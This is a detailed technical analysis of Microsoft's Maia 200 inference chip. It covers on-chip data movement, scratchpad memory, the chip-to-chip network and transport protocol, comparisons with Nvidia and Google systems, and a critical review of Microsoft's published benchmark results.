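1. The tile's control processor puts a series of copy instructions in the copy engine's queue and a series of multiply instructions in the tensor unit's queue. It usually runs ahead of the data, so it can go on to prepare later work.
2. The first copy instruction waits for "A empty". Buffer A is empty at the start, so the engine copies the first group of weights into it and signals "A full".
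3. This signal releases the first multiply instruction. While the tensor unit works on A, the copy engine fills B.
4. When the tensor unit has finished with A, it signals "A empty", and the copy engine overwrites A with the third group. The tensor unit continues with B as soon as B is full.
5. The buffers alternate until the weights run out. The last multiply instruction then signals the vector processor, which applies the model's next function to the results in tile SRAM.

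The engines signal each other directly, so the control processor doesn't supervise any of these handovers. If an operation depends on more than two conditions, a programmer can chain several instructions.

Overlapping helps most when copying and computing take about the same time. With 32 tokens, the arithmetic takes so much less time than reading the weights that overlapping them saves less than a tenth of the total. With 320 tokens, the arithmetic takes about 0.87 microseconds, nearly as long as the reading, and overlapping them cuts the total from about 1.8 microseconds to about 1. Overlapping can at most halve the total time, and it doesn't speed up reads from HBM.

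Design documents explain what Microsoft intended and how the mechanism works, but they can't establish how fast it runs in practice. In Microsoft's own benchmarks, for instance, matrix multiplications limited by memory reached at most 56% of HBM's peak bandwidth.

### Scratchpads instead of caches

All the SRAM described above is scratchpad memory, although ServeTheHome's report calls the two levels caches. A scratchpad holds whatever a program puts in it until the program overwrites it, whereas in a cache, hardware controls what is kept. Each time a program reads an address, the cache compares it with its tags, which record where each stored piece of data came from. If the data is missing, the cache fetches it from main memory and discards something else to make room, typically the least recently used (LRU) piece.

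Caches are valuable when nobody can predict which data a program will need next. Xu and colleagues argue that AI models are mostly predictable. They call a calculation "data oblivious" if its memory accesses all follow from a few parameters known when a compiler translates the program. For example, multiplying a batch of 32 tokens by the Qwen matrix uses the same addresses in the same order, whatever the text is. The compiler can therefore plan every copy in advance, so the chip doesn't need hardware to predict which data will be used next.

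Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which cache tags and the related logic added 30 to 35% to a memory's area and energy and 10 to 15% to its access time, for a combined overhead of up to 43%. One of the studies found that programs ran 13% faster on average after programmers moved them from caches to scratchpads by hand.

Those numbers come from research on embedded processors, the small chips inside other devices, some of it from 2002. The area overhead would probably be smaller in a large cache, where each tag covers more data. Nobody has published a version of Maia 200 with caches for comparison.

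Xu and colleagues also mention savings of up to four times, based on a theorem that an LRU cache with twice the capacity of a perfectly managed scratchpad fetches missing data at most twice as often. Multiplying the two factors gives four. The theorem sets a limit for the worst case, so it is a poor guide to the savings on a typical model.

Decode provides a better argument for scratchpads. At every step the chip reads all the weights, 70 GB in the earlier example, and uses each one only for that step's batch. An LRU cache would fill up with weights the chip has already used and push out activations it still needs. With a scratchpad, the program keeps the activations in place and streams the weights through a small buffer, though the chip still has to read all 70 GB from HBM.

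*CacheFlex* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a university study, found similar benefits in a simulated CPU core that can turn part of its second-level cache into a scratchpad. The change made matrix and attention kernels 1.12 to 1.44 times as fast on average and cut the memory system's energy use by 26 to 40%, depending on the width of the core's arithmetic units. The gain was largest for the widest units, which need the most data per instruction. The tests covered prefill, where on-chip memory can help more because there is more arithmetic per byte.

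Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025) argue for caches in *DCO*, writing that programming "will quickly become prohibitive" when a chip has several levels of scratchpad. They note that on chips from the Chinese company Cambricon, a fast program for adding two lists of numbers takes more than 200 lines of code and a five-stage pipeline.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose a shared cache that gets hints from software. When a calculation is planned in advance, a compiler can count how often the chip will use each piece of data, and the cache can discard a piece after its last use. In simulations of attention, this cache was up to 1.9 times as fast as an ordinary LRU cache. The result shows that a chip can exploit the predictability of AI models without giving up caches. It doesn't show that Microsoft chose wrongly, because Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their cache with a well-programmed scratchpad.

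A bad hint from software slows Zhou and colleagues' cache but never changes the result, whereas a missing semaphore on Maia could let the tensor unit read a half-filled buffer and produce wrong numbers. Microsoft's tools for Maia 100 included an analyzer for such errors, called race conditions.

### When the destination is unknown

The claim that software can plan everything is hardest to defend for mixture-of-experts models. Mixtral, for example, sends each token to two of its eight experts. A prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 20,000 assignments, an average of 2,500 per expert, but a particular expert might get 1,000 or 6,000, and the number isn't determined until the model runs. A completely fixed schedule would have to allow for all 10,000 tokens at every expert, which is four times the actual work.

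Xu and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much this matters. They first call mixture-of-experts models a prime example of data movement that the chip can schedule only at run time, but later, when arguing against caches, they list these models among "some small exceptions" to predictability. The first description fits current models better, since every top-ranked open-source model used a mixture-of-experts architecture by November 2025, according to *Streaming Tensor Programs* (Sohn, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

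On Maia 200, the program sets up the copy operations and their semaphores before the routing decision, leaving only the destinations unspecified. After the vector processor chooses the experts, the control processor starts the prepared copies, and the copy engines read the destination addresses from the vector processor's list.

All of this happens inside one tile, so the decision doesn't have to cross the chip and back. Xu and colleagues say that the handover to the control processor takes "a small number of cycles", but they don't give the number. In every layer that has experts, the control processor can't run ahead as usual, because it needs the list before it can start the copies. The tile's tensor unit has to wait unless the tile has other work to do.

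Fast routing also doesn't fix the uneven workload. If one expert gets 6,000 tokens and another gets 1,000, the tiles working for the second will finish early unless software reassigns them. Maia's control processors run ordinary C or C++ programs, so they can adjust the amount of work at run time. It is unclear how well they do this, because Qwen 2.5 7B, the model that Xu and colleagues ran from end to end, has no experts.

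Sohn and colleagues studied this problem on spatial dataflow accelerators, which include SambaNova's chips. They found that existing programming methods often forced developers to use fixed schedules for work that varies. They simulated a method that changes the size of the blocks and how the work is divided while the model runs. Dividing the work dynamically made individual parts of models 1.14 to 2.72 times as fast. Together, the changes made a complete mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, up to 1.27 times as fast, with 69% less on-chip memory and 54% fewer compute resources.

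Maia's circuits differ from SambaNova's, so these percentages don't apply directly to Maia, but they suggest that fixed schedules waste more of a chip's memory and arithmetic units than of its time.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence for dataflow designs. In figures that Sohn and colleagues took from earlier work, GPUs used less than half of their peak HBM bandwidth when running two Llama models. A SambaNova system with half the peak bandwidth generated tokens up to twice as fast. But one of the authors works at SambaNova, and both models were the predictable kind, with no mixture-of-experts layers.

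### Who does the scheduling

Microsoft intends compilers to write most of the schedules that Maia's hardware follows, while experts can control individual copies in the most important kernels. For Maia 100, Xu and Ramakrishnan estimated that a version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, took hundreds of lines in Triton and thousands in Microsoft's low-level interface. With Triton, the compiler handled semaphores, memory and alternating buffers.

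The short version may be slower. *Task-Based Tensor Computations on Modern GPUs* (2025) found that automated systems like Triton can fall short of expert code on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft can pay experts to tune kernels for a few very large models that run on thousands of chips, but a customer with an unusual model and a small team would depend on the compiler.

GPU programmers face much of the same work, because Nvidia has been adding similar hardware. Its Hopper generation introduced the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), which copies blocks of data with up to five dimensions. According to Nvidia's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture*, a single thread can start a large transfer while other threads continue computing. GPUs run threads in groups called warps, and programmers can also assign some warps to move data and the rest to do arithmetic.

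Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips coordinate copying and computation almost as Maia does. In MLC's tutorial *Async Coordination*, each buffer has a "full" barrier and an "empty" barrier. The copy engine signals that a buffer is full, the tensor core multiplies its contents, and the buffer is then free for the next copy. Blackwell also has a separate on-chip memory for matrix multiplication results, as *MpFA* (2026) describes, so its tensor cores no longer keep them in the threads' own storage.

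Xu and colleagues reply that Nvidia added these features to a design built around threads, and the combination has been awkward. Nvidia had to redesign its matrix instructions between Hopper and Blackwell, which broke compatibility with earlier code. Maia had explicit data movement from the start, and it uses dedicated control processors where a GPU would use ordinary threads. Xu and colleagues expect this to save energy, but they publish no measurements comparing Maia with a GPU.

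The compatibility problem mainly affects experts who hand-tune kernels. Nvidia says that applications following its guidelines should typically run faster on Hopper without any changes. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes how FlashAttention's developers reworked its hand-tuned kernels for Hopper and then for Blackwell.

Maia's programmers will probably need to do such rewrites too. Maia 100 had 16 clusters of four tiles, and its tensor unit worked on blocks with 16 rows. Maia 200 has four clusters of nine or ten tiles and blocks with 32 rows, so a kernel that assigned work to individual tiles on the older chip would need a new schedule.

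Nvidia is now trying to automate some of this work for programmers. HiHAT's *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) describes a system in which programmers divide the data into blocks and the system decides how to move them. Microsoft's Triton compiler does a similar task on Maia 200, but the chip has no hardware cache to compensate if the compiler schedules data movement poorly.

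## Design documents: how thousands of chips are joined

Maia 200's copy engines can write into the memory of other chips, which the largest models depend on because they don't fit on one chip. Xu and colleagues at Microsoft write that the system is meant mainly for models with trillions of weights. In MXFP4, a model with one trillion weights takes up about 530 GB, two and a half times the HBM on one chip. In FP8, the weights alone need five chips.

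Operators also split smaller models across several chips to combine their memory bandwidth. Four chips could produce each token in a quarter of the time if exchanging results took no time, and the network determines how close they get to that speed.

### What the chips send each other

The traffic between chips depends on how the operator divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits every large matrix across several chips. Each chip multiplies the same tokens by its part of the weights, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next step. This usually takes two exchanges per layer, or 56 per token for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers.

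These exchanges are small, about 7 KB for each token in the batch, so delay matters more than bandwidth. Xu and colleagues estimate that a small message takes up to 4 microseconds to get through Maia's switches. At that rate, 56 exchanges would add 0.22 milliseconds to each token, compared with the 0.5 milliseconds four chips need to read all of Qwen's weights in BF16. Davies and colleagues at Nvidia put the acceptable delay at about one microsecond.

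Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers. A chip sends its results to the next one only once per token, which is very little traffic. But the token still has to pass through all the layers in order, so this method doesn't shorten the wait for any one user.

Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) cites Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 384 experts and uses eight for each token. In each layer with experts, a chip may have to send a token's activations to eight other chips and collect eight results. All the chips do this at once with different tokens, so any chip may need to reach any other. This pattern, called all-to-all, is the hardest for a network to carry.

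### The four-chip tray

Each Maia 200 has 28 Ethernet ports, whose controllers are built into the die. Each port carries 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) in each direction, for a total of 1.4 TB/s out and 1.4 TB/s in. Dighe and Levin also give a figure of 2.8 TB/s, which is the sum of the two directions. They write that putting the controllers on the die avoids the power and cost of separate network cards.

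Four chips sit on one tray, a unit that slides into a rack. Twenty of each chip's ports connect to the other three chips without a switch. Seven go to one neighbor (350 GB/s), seven to the chip diagonally opposite (350 GB/s) and six to the other neighbor (300 GB/s). Software can even out the difference by sending another 50 GB/s to that neighbor through the switches.

Dighe and Levin call this group a fully connected quad and intend it for tensor parallelism. The four chips together have 864 GB of HBM, so the trillion-weight model in MXFP4 fits on one tray and leaves about 330 GB for KV caches. The frequent small exchanges can then all stay on the tray.

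The layout is a variant of HammingMesh, a network design from 2022. Torsten Hoefler and Marco Heddes worked on HammingMesh and later co-wrote the Maia paper. Both designs combine fixed links on a board with switched links between boards, and Microsoft added the diagonal connections.

### Planes and switches

Each chip's remaining eight ports connect to switches, which form four identical networks called planes, with two of the ports on each plane. If a switch fails in one plane, the chips attached to it should still have the other three planes, which provide 300 of their 400 GB/s.

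A plane has two tiers of 128-port switches. A first-tier switch uses 96 ports for the 48 chips in its rack, two per chip, and the other 32 as uplinks to as many as 32 second-tier switches. A second-tier switch can connect to 128 first-tier switches, one in each rack. A network domain can therefore have at most 48 × 128 = 6,144 chips.

With 96 ports facing the chips and 32 facing the other racks, the network is oversubscribed by 3 to 1. If all 48 chips in a rack send data to other racks at full speed, each gets only a third of its switched bandwidth. What a chip can send therefore depends on the destination:

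| Destination | Chips within reach | Bandwidth for one chip, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Same tray | 3 | 1,000 GB/s over direct links |
| Other trays in the same rack | 44 | 400 GB/s |
| Other racks | 6,096 | 133 GB/s if every chip is sending, up to 400 GB/s if the uplinks are free |

Xu and colleagues report 8.6 petabytes per second of network bandwidth for the full system. That figure adds up the bandwidth of every port on every chip, including the links within trays. Only about 0.8 petabytes per second can pass between racks.

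The maximum of 6,144 chips is also a design figure. Xu and colleagues write that smaller configurations are in use, and that more tiers of switches could connect hundreds of thousands of chips. ServeTheHome reports that Microsoft showed the full layout of 128 racks at Hot Chips, but a slide doesn't prove that Microsoft has built a system that size.

### How a message travels

Microsoft wrote its own protocol for dividing data into packets, sending them across the network and recovering from errors. The protocol, called the AI Transport Layer (ATL), is now in its second version. Its packets have standard Ethernet and internet headers, so ordinary switches from several manufacturers can forward them.

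ATL extends the semaphores that coordinate work inside a chip to pairs of chips. The receiver controls when a transfer can begin:

1. A control processor on the sending chip queues a send instruction. It names the data, a semaphore to wait for and a semaphore to signal at the end.
2. A control processor on the receiving chip queues a matching receive instruction, which names the memory where the data should go.
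3. When that memory is free, the receiver's semaphore fires and its network controller sends the address to the sender.
4. The sender's controller waits until it has the address and its own semaphore shows that the data is ready.
5. It then writes the data straight into the receiver's SRAM or HBM, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA).
6. The receiver signals its completion semaphore, which can start a calculation that needs the data. An acknowledgment goes back to the sender, where a second semaphore shows that the transfer is complete.

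The sender transmits data only when the receiver has room for it. The data stays in the sender's memory until the acknowledgment arrives, so the network controllers don't need buffers for copies. This helps keep the controllers small enough for 28 of them to fit on a crowded die.

The drawback is that the extra message in step 3 adds delay. A 4 KB message takes only 0.08 microseconds to transmit on one port, far less than the address may need to cross the network. Xu and colleagues say the system works best with messages larger than 4 KB, which are common in AI. Software can hide the delay by queuing the receive instruction early, so the address arrives before the data is ready.

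The controller splits a large message into packets and spreads them over several ports and paths, a technique called packet spraying. In an ordinary Ethernet network, switches choose a path by calculating a number from the packet's header. Packets from one transfer usually have the same header and take the same path, so two large transfers can collide on one link while other links sit idle. ATL varies one header field, the UDP source port, from packet to packet and reuses values that have recently led to good paths.

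Sprayed packets can arrive in any order, so both controllers keep a bitmap, a list with one bit per packet, to track which ones have arrived. The bitmap also allows ATL to use selective retransmission. If the third of 100 packets is lost, the sender repeats only that packet, whereas an older method called go-back-N would resend packets 3 to 100.

Packet loss should be rare, because a switch that is filling up can signal its neighbors to pause. ATL also limits how much unacknowledged data a sender can have in transit. It encrypts data from chip to chip with AES-256, so someone with access to a switch or cable can't read a customer's prompts.

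Xu and colleagues say that ATL influenced Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard that adapts Ethernet to AI and scientific computing. They say the receiver-driven exchange inspired the standard's "AI Base" profile. They are well placed to know, since Hoefler also co-wrote a 2025 paper on the design of Ultra Ethernet, but they aren't neutral. The dates fit their account, as Hoefler, Heddes and Sherry Xu were among the inventors on a US patent for communication between chips granted in January 2024.

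### What the direct links save

Xu and colleagues say the network accounts for less than 20% of the system's cost. They attribute this to the built-in controllers, the simple protocol and the fixed links, which need fewer cables and no switches. They don't break the figure down or say which parts they count as network, so nobody outside Microsoft can check it.

Maia's four planes need an estimated 640 switches for 6,144 chips, with 128 first-tier and 32 second-tier switches in each plane. Without oversubscription, each first-tier switch would have to reserve half its ports for uplinks, and the same eight ports per chip would require 1,152 switches. Connecting all 28 ports per chip to a network without oversubscription would take 4,032. The direct links therefore save far more switches than the oversubscription does.

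Most of a chip's bandwidth goes to the three other chips on its tray. If the 48 chips in a rack exchange equal amounts of data with each other, only 3 of each chip's 47 destinations are on its own tray, so 20 of its 28 ports carry 6% of its traffic. The other 94% has to go through the eight switched ports, which limits the chip to about 425 GB/s of its nominal 1,400 GB/s.

Microsoft's own benchmarks show the same weakness on a smaller scale. ServeTheHome reports a peak of 655 GB/s for all-to-all exchanges and almost 1.3 TB/s for all-reduce, which adds up results from all the chips. The 655 GB/s figure may come from a test with eight chips on two trays, where the limit would be 700 GB/s.

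### Does inference need less all-to-all traffic?

Dighe and Levin expect inference to need less all-to-all traffic than training, with good reason. A training run joins all its chips in a single job, and they have to synchronize the new weights after every step. For inference, an operator can run hundreds of separate copies of a model, and chips in different copies don't need to communicate.

The August paper is less reassuring. Xu and colleagues write there that mixture-of-experts models "often require all-to-all communication at extremely high bandwidths", and list these models among the trends that shaped the chip. Levin and Dighe co-wrote both documents. Nvidia similarly explains on its developer blog that, to serve inference to many users efficiently, operators spread the experts over many GPUs and use large batches, which creates intensive all-to-all traffic.

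A rough calculation shows when this becomes a problem for Maia. Suppose a model sends each token to eight experts in each of 60 layers, and a token's activations are 7,000 one-byte numbers. Each token then generates 6.7 MB of traffic, including the results that come back. If each chip handles 140 tokens per decode step, it has to send about 0.94 GB. That takes 2.4 milliseconds at the 400 GB/s available within a rack and 7 milliseconds at the 133 GB/s available between racks. Microsoft's target for a whole step is 20 to 30 milliseconds, so decode could tolerate either delay.

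Prefill is harder. If each chip processes 10,000 prompt tokens, it sends 67 GB, which takes 0.17 seconds within a rack and 0.5 seconds between racks. The transfer between racks alone exceeds Microsoft's strictest first-token target of 0.3 seconds.

Software can reduce these times. Microsoft's communication library, MCCL, overlaps transfers with arithmetic and can arrange exchanges in stages to cut traffic. For example, if three of a token's experts are in the same distant rack, the sender could transmit one copy to that rack, and a chip there could forward it to the others. Uneven demand increases the times, because the chip holding a popular expert receives more than its share of the traffic.

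The simplest way to avoid the 3-to-1 oversubscription is to keep each copy of a model inside one rack. A rack holds 48 × 216 GB = 10.4 TB of HBM, about ten times what a trillion-weight model needs in FP8. Current models can therefore mostly avoid the oversubscription, which leaves the 400 GB/s between trays as the main network limit. The oversubscription would become a problem if models outgrew a rack, or if operators wanted to spread the experts over hundreds of chips so that each chip had fewer weights to read.

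Operators who run prefill and decode on different chips also have to move the KV cache between them. The 42.9 GB cache from the earlier Llama example of a 128,000-token conversation takes 0.11 seconds to move within a rack and 0.32 seconds between busy racks. This transfer happens once per request, so it delays the start of an answer but doesn't slow generation after that.

### Nvidia's switches

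Nvidia connects its GPUs with NVLink, its own link technology. In its rack-scale systems, all 72 GPUs in a rack connect to the same set of NVLink switches. Nvidia describes this network as non-blocking, meaning every GPU can send at full speed at once. Each GPU has 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth in the Blackwell generation and 3.6 TB/s in the newer Rubin. Nvidia counts both directions, so the figures comparable to Maia's 1.4 TB/s are 0.9 and 1.8 TB/s.

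A Blackwell GPU has less total bandwidth than a Maia 200, but it can use all of it to communicate with any GPU in the rack. The prefill exchange that takes Maia 0.17 seconds within a rack would take 0.07 seconds on Blackwell. For tensor parallelism among four chips, Maia has slightly more bandwidth, and its traffic doesn't have to go through a switch.

Nvidia needs more and faster switches to provide this flexibility. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, a Rubin rack has nine switches, with 28 TB/s each. A Maia rack needs five, including its share of the second tier, and each handles 12.8 TB/s counted the same way.

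NVLink's fast network also stops at 72 GPUs in these systems. Nvidia calls this a "scale-up" network, which makes a group of chips work almost as one, and links many groups through a slower "scale-out" network that uses InfiniBand or Ethernet. According to ServeTheHome, Maia has no separate scale-out network because the same Ethernet connects chips within and between racks. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Maia's successor also uses a single Ethernet network.

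Ethernet also lets Microsoft choose among several switch makers instead of depending on Nvidia. Nvidia offers its links and switches to hyperscalers that design their own chips, through its NVLink Fusion program. NVLink would have given Microsoft a faster network between trays, but Microsoft would have had to buy an essential part of every rack from Nvidia while trying to rely on it less.

### Google's torus and its replacement

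Each chip in Google's TPU v7 links directly to six neighbors, two in each of three dimensions, with no packet switches in between. The links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, which makes the grid a three-dimensional torus. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a bandwidth of 200 GB/s per link in both directions combined, or 600 GB/s each way for the whole chip.

Google's chips are arranged in cubes of 4 × 4 × 4, with one cube per rack. According to Google Cloud, optical circuit switches connect the cubes into systems of up to 9,216 chips. Each switch creates a fixed light path between two points and doesn't read individual packets. Google can change the paths to form systems of different sizes.

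| System | Chips in one network | Bandwidth per chip, each way | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | 6,144 | 1.4 TB/s, of which 0.4 TB/s can leave the tray | Direct links among four chips, then two tiers of Ethernet switches |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | NVLink switches |
| Nvidia Rubin | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | NVLink switches |
| Google TPU v7 | 9,216 | 0.6 TB/s | Direct links to six neighbors, with optical switches between cubes |

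A torus works well when chips mostly communicate with their neighbors. In an all-to-all exchange, however, data passes through many other chips on the way and uses up their bandwidth. One of Google's standard configurations has 2,048 chips in an 8 × 16 × 16 grid. A cut through the middle crosses 256 links, which together carry 25.6 TB/s in each direction. Half of the traffic in an all-to-all exchange crosses that cut, so each of the 1,024 chips on either side can send at most 50 GB/s in total. The same number of Maia chips could each send about 133 GB/s, despite the oversubscription.

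Google has since dropped the torus for inference but kept it for training. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a new chip for each. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the inference chip, TPU 8i, uses a new network called Boardfly because any chip may need to communicate with any other to route a token in a mixture-of-experts model. Google came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Dighe and Levin about which kind of work needs more all-to-all traffic.

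Boardfly nevertheless resembles Maia's network in its lowest layer, where four chips on a board are directly connected. Eight boards form a group, and optical switches link up to 36 groups. In a system of 1,024 chips, the longest route is seven hops, compared with 16 on a torus. Gupta and Mugazambi report that this cuts delays by up to 50% in communication-heavy work.

A message between any two of Maia's 6,144 chips passes through at most three switches, so the number of hops, Google's main complaint about the torus, is not a problem. Maia's disadvantage is the limited bandwidth outside the tray, which Microsoft can't fix by rearranging the cables.

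Operators can reconfigure the connections between Google's older TPUs more freely than those between Maia chips. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (Green and Thottethodi, 2026) studies how to do this with TPU v4 and v5p chips for higher all-to-all throughput. On Maia, an operator could reconnect only the eight switched ports, because the other 20 always lead to the same three chips.

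## Microsoft's own measurements

Microsoft published measurements of Maia 200 in the August 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues and in its Hot Chips talk, which ServeTheHome reported live. The engineers tested single operations on one chip, data exchanges between chips, and one complete language model. The table lists the best result from each test. The limit in the last column is what the hardware could do without any delays.

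| Test | Set-up | Best result | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication limited by arithmetic, BF16 | One chip, 36 tiles at 2 GHz | 1,176 teraFLOPS | 99.69% |
| The same, FP8 | As above | About 4,530 teraFLOPS | 96% |
| Matrix multiplication limited by memory, BF16 | As above | 3.6 TB/s | 51.4% |
| The same, FP8 | As above | 3.9 TB/s | 56% |
| Attention | Not stated | 1.65 petaFLOPS | 35% if the inputs were FP8 |
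| Gather, small messages | Eight chips on two trays | About 5 microseconds | 78% |
| Gather, large messages | As above | About 1.3 TB/s per chip | 94% |
| All-reduce, BF16 | Not stated | Almost 1.3 TB/s | About 93% |
| All-to-all | Not stated | 655 GB/s | 94% if eight chips took part |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, complete model | One chip, 16,384 earlier tokens | 2,434 tokens per second | "More than 70%", according to Xu and colleagues |

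Xu and colleagues give their matrix and gather results as percentages, so the absolute values in those rows are calculated from the limits.

### Matrix multiplication

Xu and colleagues picked 6,143 combinations of matrix sizes relevant to inference and ran each one in BF16 and in FP8, with BF16 output in both cases. In every run the chip read both matrices from HBM and wrote the result back, so data left in SRAM from one run couldn't speed up the next. They repeated each multiplication until the total time passed one millisecond, which made the timer's error negligible. The results barely varied, which they attribute to the explicit scheduling and the absence of caches.

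In the best BF16 result, the tensor units lost only about three cycles in a thousand. This is good evidence that the copy engines and semaphores keep the tensor units supplied with data when there is enough arithmetic to overlap with the copying. FP8 is a harder test because the tensor units take in twice as many bytes per cycle, but the chip still reached 96%.

These percentages are based on a 2 GHz clock. The best results are 93% of Microsoft's advertised peak in BF16 and 89% in FP8.

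Xu and colleagues also make a small mistake with each peak figure. For BF16, they give the correct peak of 1,180 teraFLOPS, but the product they print, 262.14 × 4 × 9, equals 9,437, which is the FP4 peak. For FP8, they give 4,785 teraFLOPS instead of 4,719. If they used that figure to calculate the 96%, the true share is only slightly higher, at 97%.

In the same passage, Xu and colleagues write that the chip exceeds 90% of its BF16 peak for matrix multiplications with more than 58 trillion operations. Few multiplications in inference are that large. The biggest one in a layer of Qwen 2.5 7B takes 1.4 trillion operations for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, so by this account the chip would fall short of 90% even on a long prompt.

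The intended threshold was probably 58 billion operations, not 58 trillion. Multiplying two 3,072 × 3,072 matrices takes about 58 billion operations, and that is a natural size to test. A square multiplication with 58 trillion operations would have an arithmetic intensity of about 10,000 operations per byte, twice the highest value in the test. If the threshold is 58 billion, Qwen's largest layer multiplication would pass 90% of the peak with about 430 tokens, and nearly all prefill work on long prompts would run close to the peak.

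### Half the bandwidth

The chip did much worse when memory bandwidth was the limit. It used at most 51.4% of its HBM bandwidth in BF16 and 56% in FP8. ServeTheHome reported from the talk that Maia gets very close to its roofline, but this is true only of compute-bound work. Roofline graphs normally use logarithmic scales, which make a shortfall of half look small.

Of the matrix results, this one matters most for decode, which is usually memory-bound. In the earlier example, a 70 GB model serves 140 requests with 1 GB of cache each. At the full 7 TB/s, one step takes 30 milliseconds, the slower of Microsoft's two targets. At 56% of that bandwidth, it takes 54 milliseconds, so each user gets 19 tokens per second instead of 33.

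The operator could get back to 30 milliseconds by cutting the batch to 47 requests, but the chip's total output would then drop from 4,700 tokens per second to about 1,600. Losing 44% of the bandwidth cuts output by two thirds because fewer requests share each reading of the weights. To meet the 20-millisecond target, the operator would have to cut the batch from 70 requests to eight.

Real decode may be faster than this. Xu and colleagues attribute the low figure to the matrices' small size, since the chip passed 50% only when the matrices in a BF16 multiplication totaled more than 113.5 MiB (119 MB). They add that larger matrices quickly become compute-bound.

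That holds for the matrices tested, which all had an arithmetic intensity of at least 85 in BF16. An intensity of 85 requires a batch of at least 85 tokens, so the test left out the small batches where memory matters most. With 32 tokens, for example, the intensity stays below 32 however large the weight matrix is, and the multiplication remains memory-bound.

The chip could well do better with those. Near the corner of the roofline, reading and arithmetic take almost equally long, so failing to overlap them adds the most time. Further left, there is little arithmetic to overlap with the reading. The benchmark also treats every multiplication as a separate job, whereas in a running model the copy engines could start fetching the next layer's weights early.

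Sohn and colleagues collected results in which GPUs used less than half of their bandwidth, so 56% isn't obviously worse. The comparison is loose, though, because those results came from complete models.

### Attention

ServeTheHome reports the attention result as "an effective peak of 1.65 PFLOPS" but doesn't give the number format or the length of the text. The format can't have been BF16 throughout, because that figure is higher than the chip's BF16 peak. With FP8 inputs, the result would be 35% of the chip's FP8 peak at 2 GHz.

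The result must come from prefill or something like it. In decode, attention mostly consists of reading the KV cache. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 attention heads that share four sets of keys and values, so seven heads use each number the chip reads. That gives an intensity of about 7 operations per byte and a ceiling of 49 teraFLOPS.

Softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, runs on the slower vector processors, and this probably explains the gap between 35% in attention and 96% in plain multiplication. Microsoft's kernel alternates between several blocks to keep both kinds of processor busy, but the slower one still limits the overall speed.

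A rough calculation supports this. With 128 numbers per head, a common size, each score takes 512 operations on the tensor unit. At 1.65 petaFLOPS, the chip handles 3.2 trillion scores per second. The vector processors of 36 tiles each process 256 numbers per cycle, so they have fewer than six cycles per score to find the largest score, calculate an exponential, add up the results and convert them to a narrower format.

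Microsoft seems to have noticed the same problem. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the next chip has new vector instructions for softmax and for converting values to low-precision formats.

Together, the two measurements give a better estimate of the wait before an answer starts. In the first section's example, a 70-billion-weight model took 0.28 seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt at an ideal 5 petaFLOPS. At the best measured FP8 speed, it takes 0.31 seconds. Attention in a model shaped like Llama 3, with 80 layers of 64 heads, adds about 0.08 seconds at 1.65 petaFLOPS. One chip would need roughly 0.4 seconds, which misses Microsoft's strictest target of 0.3 seconds but is well within the rest of its target range.

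### Exchanges between chips

For communication, Xu and colleagues tested the gather operation (allgather), in which every chip ends up with the data of all the others. They used eight chips on two trays and compared the results with a lower bound on the time:

shortest possible time = the larger of (4 microseconds) and (data received ÷ 1.4 TB/s)

The first term is the delay of a small message through the switches, and the second is the time to receive the data at full bandwidth. They are equal at 5.6 MB.

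The engineers tried two methods. In the direct method, each chip sends its data straight to the other seven, and no message has to wait for another. In the ring method, each chip passes pieces of data to the next chip in a circle. A piece needs seven steps to reach every chip, so the ring is slow for small messages, but it keeps every chip sending and receiving constantly. Xu and colleagues expected the direct method to be faster for small messages and the ring to be faster for large ones. In production, a communication library uses whichever is faster.

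Large gathers reached 94% of the bound, so the links deliver nearly all of their nominal bandwidth when the traffic pattern suits them. Small gathers reached 78%, so they take about 5.1 microseconds instead of 4. Decode depends mainly on the small ones. A batch of 32 tokens in Qwen produces exchanges of about 230 KB, far below 5.6 MB. With 56 exchanges per token, a model split across two trays would spend about 0.29 milliseconds on them, compared with the 0.22 calculated earlier from 4 microseconds. Chips on a single tray should be faster because their messages don't pass through a switch.

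ServeTheHome's reported all-reduce result is close to the result for large gathers. If the all-to-all test also used eight chips on two trays, the chips reached 94% of the maximum the link layout allows, and better software could improve that only slightly.

The gather test used eight chips in two trays of one rack, about a thousandth of the largest network domain. This setup doesn't use the second tier of switches, so the test doesn't measure how the network behaves when thousands of chips compete for the links between racks. Large mixture-of-experts models could depend on that behavior.

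### The test with a complete model

Xu and colleagues ran one language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, end to end on "a Maia 200 chip". They called standard kernels one after another from PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and didn't merge any steps to save memory traffic. They checked the implementation for correctness against existing GPU software. The test covers decode, with the model generating the next token when 16,384 are already in the cache. They report 2,434 tokens per second, "more than 70% of the estimated maximum performance".

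That can't be the speed of a single request with the data sizes the paper gives. The weights take up two bytes each, 14.14 GB in total, and the KV cache for 16,384 tokens adds 0.94 GB. (The paper labels these sizes GiB and MiB, but calculating them from the matrix shapes gives GB and MB.) At 7 TB/s, the chip needs 2.15 milliseconds to read the 15.08 GB, which allows at most 464 tokens per second. For one request to run at 2,434 tokens per second, the HBM would have to deliver 36.7 TB/s. The chip's SRAM can't make up the difference, since it holds less than 2% of the data.

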